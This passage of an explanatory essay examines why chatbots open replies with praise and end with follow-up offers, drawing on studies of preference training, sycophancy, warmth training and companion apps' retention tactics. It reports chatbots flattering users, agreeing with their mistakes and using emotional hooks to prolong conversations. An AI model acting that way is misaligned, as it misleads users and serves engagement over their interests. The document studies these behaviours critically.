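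The bias towards familiar wording explains why one compliment displaces the others more easily than it explains why replies open with praise. Once a model has learned to open with praise, raters who like conventional wording will push it towards "Great question!" and away from "What a thoughtful thing to ask!" But although "Great question!" is a familiar phrase, it may be a less typical opening than going straight to the point. Zhang and colleagues used a base model to measure familiarity, and Lin and colleagues found that base models tend to rank the "Great" of "Great question" low at the start of an answer.

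*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence for single words. Its list of overused words, drawn from a comparison with a base version of Llama, includes 28 of the 32 that earlier studies had discussed. In an experiment, human evaluators favoured text containing such words, which suggests that human feedback helped to spread them. The study leaves open whether this preference reflects who the evaluators were or how the rating task works. Someone with a few minutes to compare two answers may take a polished word as a sign of quality, and could plausibly treat a polite opener the same way.

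### Public leaderboards reward cheerfulness

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The votes produce a public ranking, and developers like to be near the top. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) showed that the ranking changed when the analysis accounted for length and formatting.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added emoji and tone to that analysis. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore whether the subject itself was cheerful. According to Arena, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Adjusting the ranking for style and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7.

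Voters may have been rewarding expressiveness as much as cheerfulness. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, in 54% of cases, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. The analysis is also observational, as its authors point out, so cheerful models may have won because they gave better answers. Each tone label also covers a whole conversation, so it can't be used to tell whether any reply opened with "Great question!"

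Meta had tuned a version of Llama 4 for this kind of vote. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". However, that version was experimental, and the link between leaderboards and the stock phrases in ordinary chatbots is still a plausible guess.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

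The preferences in these studies are mostly modest, but preference training can amplify them until a chatbot opens nearly every reply with the same phrase.

Reward models usually score replies so that the difference d between two scores gives the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply, as 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). If two replies are identical except that one opens with "Great question!" and scores 0.3 higher, raters would choose that one about 57% of the time, which is a weak preference.

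Preference training looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. A number, β, sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the new model close to the original, and a small one lets it drift further. The best solution to this problem has a simple form, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Rafailov and colleagues:

**new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)**

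The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the original model uses the opener in 20% of its replies, and β is 0.1.

- Before training, the odds of the opener are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- The reward advantage multiplies these odds by exp(0.3 / 0.1) = exp(3), which is about 20.1.
- The new odds are 0.25 × 20.1, or about 5.0.
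- The new probability is 5.0 / 6.0, or about 83%.

Raters favoured the opener in 57 of 100 comparisons, but the trained model uses it in 83 of 100 replies. Training rewards the model for producing replies that are likely to win each comparison, not for matching the raters' proportions, and adding the opener improves the odds every time. Only the penalty stops the model from always using it.

The result depends heavily on the numbers:

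| Original use | Reward advantage | β | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 1 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 20% | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1% |

Even if preference training does most of the amplifying, the example answers matter because a phrase that starts out rare needs much more amplification to become common, as the fifth row shows. In the last row, raters dislike the opener as mildly as they liked it before, and it nearly vanishes, so the same process could also remove a stock phrase.

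The calculation assumes that the opener has the same advantage in every reply, that replies with and without it are otherwise equally good, and that training reaches the best solution, which real training only approximates. The 0.3 is only an illustration. For the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the average advantage of agreeable wording may have been close to zero, in which case this process would not have made the wording more common. If a judge chose the agreeable version 80% of the time, the advantage would be about 1.4, which at β = 0.1 is enough to make the wording almost universal.

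Choosing among several drafts has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) represents the pressure to score well with a number N, where a larger N favors the highest-scoring replies more strongly. Suppose a developer has the original model write eight replies to each question and trains it on the one that scores highest. If the replies are otherwise equal, one with the opener wins whenever any of the eight has it. If the original model uses the opener in 20% of replies, that happens 1 − 0.8⁸ of the time, again about 83%.

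Typicality bias also rewards phrases that are already common. Zhang and colleagues show that when answers are equally good, this bias raises each original probability to a power greater than 1, after which the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose a model always opens with one of three compliments, at rates of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the power is 2. The new rates are about 66%, 24% and 11%. The most common compliment becomes more common even though nobody thought it made a better answer.

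Raters also can't easily notice that a phrase is overused, because they compare two replies to one question. A compliment that would annoy them the hundredth time may look like ordinary politeness. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect the overuse either, because the reply doesn't show how often the chatbot has used the same opener with other people.

### Why the first words are especially prone to fixing

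Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the early tokens of a reply most. After about the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. Yang and colleagues also found the sharpest narrowing at the start of a reply, where fine-tuning could reduce the branching factor (the effective number of options for the next token) from 12 to 1.2. If there were only two possible tokens, 1.2 would mean probabilities of roughly 95% and 5%.

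One likely reason is that every example reply gives the model evidence about how replies begin, whatever its subject. An answer about eggs teaches the model little about what to write in an answer about tax, but its first word still helps the model learn how to start one. All 2.2 million of Olmo 3 Instruct's examples would have provided this evidence.

Correctness also does little to restrict how a reply opens. A reward model should give a lower score to an answer that says "three minutes" when the egg needs eleven, but the answer is equally correct whether it begins with "Sure!", "Certainly!" or "A large egg". Small preferences about style can therefore determine which opening scores higher. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about creative writing, where typicality acts as a tiebreaker between answers of equal quality.

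The model then has to continue from whatever opening it has produced. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on chatbots' habit of correcting themselves for effect, points out that a language model cannot take back a token once it has generated it. A chatbot that has begun with "Great" will most likely go on to "question", and the user sees both words, whereas a person who typed the phrase could delete it on reading the draft.

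Replies on every subject also have an ending, so closing offers could become fixed for similar reasons, though the evidence for this is weaker. Lin and colleagues found that tuned models often produced words inviting more questions, but they averaged their results by distance from the start of the reply. Because replies vary in length, those averages can't show how much fine-tuning changes the last sentence.

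### Why a phrase repeats within a conversation

A chatbot processes the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own earlier answers. If its first answer began with "Great question!", the model predicts its second answer from text that includes that phrase.

Language models readily imitate earlier text in a prompt or conversation. Lin and colleagues showed this with base models, which have had no fine-tuning. They wrote a prompt with general instructions and as few as three sample exchanges, in which each answer began by affirming the question and ended with an engaging summary. With this prompt alone, strong base models answered about as well as some fine-tuned ones. A chatbot can imitate its own earlier answers in the same way, and by the fourth question it has three of them.

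Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually fell as a reply grew longer, in both base and tuned models. When they replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own new text. The fall therefore came largely from the model's conditioning on what it had just written. Fine-tuning made the branching factor start lower and fall faster.

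These experiments suggest that using a stock frame probably makes it more likely to appear again, but neither measured that directly. Lin and colleagues supplied the sample answers themselves, and Yang and colleagues did not follow a phrase from one reply to the next. A direct test could delete the opener from the first reply in half of a large set of conversations, then compare how often it appeared in the second reply in each half.

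### What the most direct test found

The study that comes closest to testing these causes is about a different habit. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which Chinese readers often cite as a mark of AI writing. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate of the human texts. The researchers then looked for its source in several stages of training.

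They compared saved copies of five families of open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all five, the construction was more common after training on example answers than in the base model. In the two families that also had a copy from after preference training, it was more common still in that copy. In the preference data, the share of answers with the construction was higher among preferred answers than among rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2. Those are relative differences, so the gap in percentage points may be small, but the arithmetic above shows how a small gap can grow.

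Peng and colleagues also rewrote answers to put the same content in the order "Y, not X". Three of five reward models usually scored the original order higher, even where the context gave no reason for the contrast. The fourth slightly favoured the original order, and the fifth favoured the rewritten version. Two language models used as judges chose answers that kept an unnecessary "not X" more often than answers that just stated Y, though for one of them the difference was very small. In a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup win, the judge described such a sentence as "slightly odd logically" but chose it because it read smoothly and passionately.

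All of this fits the two-step explanation, with one exception. Ten of the twelve open copies used the construction less than people did, even though training had made it more common, while the commercial models used it far more. The commercial models' training must differ in kind or strength, but the open recipes can't show how.

Peng and colleagues call their evidence on training observational. *Artificial Epanorthosis* acknowledges that, for its own subject, it infers the role of preference training from research on single words and doesn't compare models before and after that training. Wu and colleagues add that user complaints can't show what happened in the training of any particular chatbot.

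Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question for the construction they studied. Researchers would start several training runs from the same model, with the same prompts and amount of training, and change only whether the preferred answers contained that construction. They would repeat the runs with different random seeds to rule out chance. The same design would work for "Great question!", which would be easier to add, remove and count because it comes at the start of a reply.

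## Is opening praise a form of sycophancy?

"Great question!" is sycophantic if the question doesn't deserve it. A chatbot that opens every reply this way will praise some good questions, but only by chance.

People who dislike opening praise and people who think it harmless disagree about whether users take the compliment as a judgment, and whether a chatbot that compliments users is also more likely to endorse their mistakes.

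### The case that it is flattery

When a chatbot opens every answer with a compliment, users can't tell from it whether their question was good. The compliment only pleases them, as flattery does.

Real chatbots come fairly close to praising everything equally. In a study of excessive praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated how much praise each exchange warranted, based on the quality of the user's statement and the user's expected ability, and sorted the exchanges into ten groups by that estimate. For GPT-5.4, the average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but the average praise it gave stayed between 0.43 and 1.87. The other three models showed a similar pattern. The units come from a formula fitted to the researchers' own judgments, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the praise given clearly varied far less than the praise warranted.

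The researchers also had a language model sort the praise by what it complimented. Praise for insight, such as "What an insightful question!", was the most common kind and the most often excessive. This category, which covers originality, nuance and depth, appeared in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, depending on the model, and was excessive in 17.2% to 43.0%. Praise for achievement, such as getting an answer right, appeared in 13.0% to 22.9% of replies but was excessive in only 4.2% to 5.0%.

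Experts also seem to regard unwarranted praise as sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which experts disagreed about many behaviours that researchers call sycophantic, but recognised unwarranted praise fairly consistently.

### The case that it is a courtesy

A conference speaker who says "Great question!" is usually acknowledging the person who asked and gaining a few seconds to think. Hardly anyone in the audience takes it as a careful assessment of the question. Calling it flattery would be as odd as accusing the directory assistance operators in Cameron's study of flattering callers with their compulsory "thank you". On this view, a praise opener is a kind of greeting, unrelated to the judgment in the answer.

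One defence of opening praise is that it carries no information, so it can't mislead a user who knows it is automatic. This defence is weaker for new users, who may not know that. Praise may also influence experienced users. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research, some of it from the 1990s, in which praise from a computer affected people's mood and their opinion of the system even when they recognised it as insincere.

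### Four replies to the same mistake

Suppose a user writes: "Water boils sooner up a mountain, so my eggs will cook faster there, right?" The first half is true, since water boils at a lower temperature at altitude. But the eggs then sit in cooler water, so they take longer. Here are four possible replies:

| | Corrects the mistake | Agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **With praise** | "Great question! They'll actually take longer, because the boiling water is cooler up there." | "Great question! Yes, they'll be done sooner, so take them out early." |
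| **Without praise** | "They'll take longer, because the boiling water is cooler up there." | "Yes, they'll be done sooner, so take them out early." |

Either reply in the right-hand column leaves the user with an undercooked egg, whether or not it opens with a compliment. A program that searched for praise openers would flag one good answer and one bad one, and would miss the plain "Yes", which endorses the mistake just as fully.

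The compliment may also be warranted. The user has noticed something true and drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion from it, and a physics teacher might well call that a great question. The chatbot's answer is correct, and whether its opener is deserved praise or slightly sycophantic depends on the reader's standards.

False agreement isn't always sycophancy either, because the model may lack correct information about how altitude affects cooking. One way to check is to ask "Do eggs cook faster or slower up a mountain?" in a new conversation. If the model answers correctly there but agrees with the user who guessed wrong, the guess probably caused the error.

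### Praise and agreement inside the model

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used almost the same grid to study what happens inside language models. They wrote simple arithmetic and factual questions in which the user stated a belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and varied whether the belief was correct and whether the reply contained praise, such as "You are brilliant." They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no belief, which ruled out ignorance as an explanation.

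Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for replies with praise and subtracted the average for replies without it. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that distinguishes the two groups. The researchers found directions for false agreement and for correct agreement in the same way.

They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the early layers of the main model, Qwen3-30B, false and correct agreement had a similarity of about 0.99, so the model did not yet distinguish them. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

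Two patterns can look different without working independently, so the researchers also changed the activations while the model was writing:

**new activations = original activations + α × direction**

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. If praise and false agreement came from one tendency to please, strengthening either should strengthen both. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

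| Model | Behaviour strengthened | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation is clear in the two Qwen models but less complete in Llama, where a very large increase in praise came with a noticeable change in agreement. Harder tests included conversations in which a user repeatedly pressed a false belief. Strengthening false agreement made Qwen3-30B give in sooner but did not change how often it praised the user.

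This is good evidence against treating praise and agreement as one behaviour, but weaker evidence about the praise users actually see. The researchers themselves inserted the compliments into the replies and had no set of natural conversations on which to test praise. They also counted all praise of the user, deserved or not.

Opening praise and sycophantic agreement can have separate mechanisms and still occur together. If raters or an AI judge reward compliments as well as agreement, preference training can increase both. But a developer who trains a model to stop saying "Great question!" shouldn't assume that it will also stop agreeing with mistakes.

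### A friendly tone makes little difference to readers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used experiments to test whether the tone of a reply or its content affects readers' judgment. It first compared 11 models with people across 11,587 prompts and found that the models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often.

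Some of these prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models still affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. These figures count explicit approval of the user's actions, so they don't measure opening compliments.

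The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The researchers also varied the tone independently of the verdict, making half the replies warm and informal and the other half neutral and machine-like.

People who read an approving reply rated themselves about 2 points more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Tone had no statistically significant effect on either measure. The study estimated the effect of approval to within about a third of a point, so an effect of tone close to that size would have been obvious.

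The other two experiments confirmed the effect of approval. In one, 801 people were told that a reply came from either a human or an AI, and the label did not significantly change the reply's influence on their judgment. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who had the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their letters to the other person after disapproving replies, and in 50% after approving ones.

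In the egg example, this suggests that a blunt "Yes" would mislead a cook about as much as a friendly one. But Cheng and colleagues varied warmth in general, including emotion and personal connection, and did not test an opening compliment on its own. They also had no neutral condition, because readers often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

### Training a model to be warm is different

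Another large study seems to contradict this. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that making a model friendlier made it less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

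The paper's summary reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase on plain questions was smaller, at 7.4 points. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when the user expressed an emotion as well, it was 12.1 points higher. In one illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

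The researchers did several checks to find out whether warmth was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Training hadn't generally damaged them.
- Three models trained on the same replies in a cold, direct style ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.
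- The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The two studies are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of a reply but not its verdict, then measured the effect on readers. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the model that writes the replies, then measured whether its new answers were correct.

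In the egg example, rewording means adding "Great question!" to a correct answer. The user still learns that the eggs take longer, and why. Retraining changes the model's internal settings, which determine both the manner and the content of its answers. A retrained model writes a new answer, and may wrongly tell the user that the eggs will cook faster.

This is surprising because the training replies were meant to keep the original facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language often appears alongside white lies and softened criticism, so a model trained to write more warmly may also pick up those habits. They present this only as a possible explanation.

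Using a system prompt to make a model warmer falls between rewording its answers and retraining it, because the model writes a new answer but its weights don't change. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried this on three of the models, accuracy sometimes fell too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. When users expressed false beliefs, the drop reached 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

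None of this shows that training a model to say "Great question!" would make it less accurate, because the warm replies also contained empathy, informal language and validation, any of which might matter more than a compliment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* suggests that praise by itself has little effect on agreement, at least in the Qwen models. A more direct test would start half of a model's replies with "Great question!", let it finish all of them, and compare the number of errors in each half.

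### How users notice and judge flattery

Many users object to praise openers because they waste time. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Users complained about replies that began with words like "Beautiful", "Perfect" or "Fantastic". One user was tired of being told that a programming question showed real understanding and just wanted the answer.

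These users generally found opening flattery irritating rather than harmful. Their more serious complaints were about agreement, as when ChatGPT approved of a bad home repair or encouraged someone to withdraw from friends who were trying to help. An estimated 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern of this kind. About 1.4% mentioned addiction, and 0.26% of users worried that constant praise gave people an inflated view of themselves. These figures come from matching word lists against posts found with sycophancy-related keywords, so they are rough and are weak evidence about users in general.

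Some users devised their own tests. One gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways, tried another chatbot, or pretended to be a different person. Praise seems to have made some of them suspicious, but they confirmed the suspicion by checking what the chatbot would agree to.

Not everyone wanted the affirmation removed. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought it out. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, divides sycophancy into obsequiousness, excitement and uncritical agreement. People associated obsequiousness with negative qualities and excitement with positive ones, while uncritical agreement was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. An enthusiastic opener could therefore please one reader and seem grovelling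 to another.

The experiment closest to the four egg replies is *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025). In it, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, the model whose excessively flattering update OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The chatbot either complimented them, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or stayed neutral. It also either adopted their opinion or kept giving both sides. Afterwards, they rated how authentic it seemed on a 7-point scale:

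| | Kept giving both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **With compliments** | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| **Without compliments** | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The chatbot that both praised and agreed with users seemed the least authentic. Without praise, a chatbot that agreed seemed more authentic than one that gave balanced replies, and the effects on trust followed the same pattern. Removing compliments from a chatbot that agrees too readily could therefore make it more persuasive, because users would have one less reason to be suspicious. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies raised readers' confidence in the AI's integrity less when the tone was warm.

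In Sun and Wang's study, compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was associated with more trust. So praise can increase trust by making a chatbot seem personable, but it can also reduce trust by making the chatbot's agreement look insincere.

These results should be read with some caution. The differences in authenticity are at most about half a point, and the key interaction between praise and agreement accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Participants also barely noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The topic was also a matter of opinion, so adopting the user's view was not necessarily a mistake.

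People's trust in a chatbot that agrees with them seems to depend partly on whether they can tell when it is wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a chatbot, and some were given one that endorsed answers it should have recognised as false. That group relied on it only 58% of the time, and their trust fell. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, people trusted the approving chatbot more, rated its replies 9% to 15% better, and were more willing to use it again. People can check a factual claim, but they have no comparable way to check a chatbot's assurance that they were right in an argument.

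The harm from sycophancy also varies by task. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people write emails with assistants that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly.

### The user's wording matters too

How a user asks a question can affect how much a chatbot praises or agrees with them. Adding "What do you think?" to a statement nearly doubled Qwen's rate of excessive praise and raised the rates of the other three models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 7.1% to 15.2%, DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 29.1% to 35.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 10.0% to 13.9%, although Claude praised users slightly less often overall. The statements were no better, so the extra praise was a response to the request for an opinion.

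Stating a belief invites agreement in a similar way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* describes a test in which the user asks a question and guesses the answer, such as asking what lies under Denver Airport and guessing that it is a secret military base. Before the researchers changed its activations, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Some of those errors may have come from ignorance, because the test did not exclude questions the model couldn't answer.

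The user's emotions can also affect accuracy, at least in models trained to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the gap in errors between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, so friendliness from the user doesn't always widen the gap.

A user who wants an independent answer can leave out their own guess. A question such as "How does altitude affect the time it takes to boil an egg?" gives the chatbot no mistaken guess to agree with, though it may still begin its reply with "Great question!"

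### What the opener reveals about the answer

Opening with praise regardless of the question's quality is a mild form of sycophancy, because many questions don't deserve it. The praise is also a warning sign about the answer if it appears much more often before false agreement than before a correction.

Suppose 1,000 users each state a mistaken belief, and a chatbot agrees with 200 of them and corrects the other 800. If it opens 60% of each kind of reply with praise, it agrees with the user in 120 of the 600 replies that open with praise. That is 20%, the same as for all replies, so the praise doesn't help predict whether the chatbot will agree with a mistaken belief or correct it.

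Now suppose it praises 75% of the users it wrongly agrees with and 50% of those it corrects:

| | False agreement | Correction | Share with false agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| With praise | 150 | 400 | 27% |
| Without praise | 50 | 400 | 11% |

Opening praise is a warning sign here, but nearly three quarters of the replies that contain it are still correct, and a quarter of the false agreements come without it. A user who distrusted every reply that opened with praise would reject many correct answers and still accept some wrong ones.

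None of these studies measured the rates of both opening praise and false agreement in ordinary conversations. The two might well occur together in a large log, because both are common when people discuss moral or personal matters. A researcher would have to compare replies on the same subject to find out whether opening praise is itself a sign of false agreement.

An agreement opener reveals much more about whether a reply is sycophantic than opening praise does. A chatbot can say "Great question!" and then answer either "yes" or "no". But if the user wrongly says that eggs cook faster up a mountain, "You're absolutely right!" is already a wrong answer, and any correction that follows has to contradict it.

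## Do closing offers serve the user or the company's usage figures?

A closing offer can serve both. When a chatbot offers to turn a recipe into a shopping list, a user who accepts saves some work, and the company records another message. Critics suspect companies care mainly about the extra message. In May 2025, Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom accused AI companies of trying to "juice engagement" by ending answers with follow-up questions, according to Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*. He compared this to the tactics social media companies had used to grow.

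The accusation combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Closing offers make conversations longer. An experiment can test this by giving some users replies with offers and others the same replies without them.
- Companies train their chatbots, or choose between versions of them, to make conversations longer. The evidence would be in their training methods and in the figures they use to compare versions.
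- Companies add closing offers for that purpose. Only their instructions, internal documents or staff can show this.

Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, if raters prefer replies that end politely, training could produce closing offers even at a company that wanted short conversations.

Experiments have shown that some hooks keep people talking, but few have tested ordinary closing offers. One companion-app company has openly described selecting replies that make users write more. The evidence that anyone added closing offers to a general assistant for this purpose is mostly indirect.

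### Hooks in companion apps' goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps' chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged which replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user in the conversation.

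The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. It was 0% for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The published average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

Most of these manipulative replies don't resemble anything a general assistant would write. The most common type made users feel that they were leaving too soon, and others implied that the chatbot would suffer without them. The type closest to a teaser ending offered users a benefit for staying, such as a selfie. It made up 15.5% of the manipulative replies, or about 6% of all replies from the five apps that used manipulation.

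The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a prewritten farewell and received either one of the five tactics or a plain goodbye. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these six replies, though the plain goodbye was worded slightly differently, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

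| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

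The promise of "one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest. Part of the increase came from users having to write back to find out what the thing was. But participants sent 3.6 further messages on average, which means many kept writing well after asking. Their messages were about five words each.

Curiosity explains the hook's effect better than enjoyment does. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test with 1,160 people, those who got the hook were clearly more curious than those who got a plain goodbye, but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The hook also carried little risk for the company, because participants were no more inclined to stop using the app, even though they recognised the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

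The extra messages are therefore poor evidence that users benefited from staying. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the user again said they wanted to leave. Many users kept replying out of politeness. A company that counts messages would record a second goodbye as further engagement.

### Do these results apply to general assistants?

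The experiment doesn't show the effect of an ordinary closing offer, such as "Would you like me to suggest some recipes?", because none of the six replies was one. It compared something like a sign-off with hooks and emotional appeals. De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps over assistants such as ChatGPT because the apps explicitly sell an emotional relationship.

Closing offers can also appear more often than replies to a farewell. In the three sets of conversations the researchers checked, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, while an assistant can add a closing offer to every answer. This gives it far more chances to prolong a conversation, but the user usually hasn't said that they want to leave.

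Curiosity hooks probably carry over to assistants better than guilt appeals do, because a chatbot can withhold a fact on any subject, while a plea of loneliness would be odd after an explanation of income tax. The hook also worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it didn't seem to need much of a relationship. But the participants were paid to chat and had no task of their own. The hook may work less well on someone who has a task to get back to, such as boiling an egg after asking how long it takes.

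*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. Its 660 prompts were meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, one of which the researchers call user retention. On average, the models showed this behaviour in 77% of the relevant conversations, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

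"User retention" in those figures means trying to create a sense of friendship, so they don't settle whether closing offers serve the user or the company. The prompts were designed to elicit this behavior. In one, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to writes that they "could really use a friend right now". A kind reply could count as user retention, while an answer about eggs that ended with three offers of recipes might not. Kran and colleagues also tested the models without the private system prompts that companies use in their products, and all the models are now old.

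A developer could test whether ordinary closing offers help users by removing them from the replies sent to a random half of its users. Comparing message counts would not be enough, because accepting a useful offer and asking the chatbot to stop each add a message. Better measures would be whether users finished what they came to do, how long it took, and whether they used what the chatbot had offered. No major developer seems to have published such a test.

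### What happened when Chai rewarded longer conversations

The most direct evidence that a company has selected for longer conversations comes from Chai, one of the companion apps in the farewell study. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company did it.

The researchers judged replies by what Chai's customers had done, instead of paying raters to compare them. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, but not if the conversation ended there. Users could also press a button to get a different version of a reply, which the researchers treated as a sign of dissatisfaction. They trained reward models to predict these actions, had the chatbot draft four replies to each message, and sent the one with the highest score.

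They then assigned separate groups of new users to chatbots with different reward models and followed the users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
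| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13. The retention figures have a reported uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so it is unclear whether combining the two predictions works better than using the second alone.

Selecting replies that kept users writing made conversations much longer. Retention appears to have risen about twice as much when replies were selected because users didn't want them replaced, though this barely changed conversation length. A company that wants to keep its users may therefore do better by improving its answers than by prolonging conversations.

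Rewarding replies that keep the conversation going would cause worse problems in an assistant. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a large egg needs eleven minutes, and the user closes the app and boils the egg. Chai's method would count that answer as a failure. It would count "It takes longer than most people think. Want to know how long?" as a success if the user wrote back.

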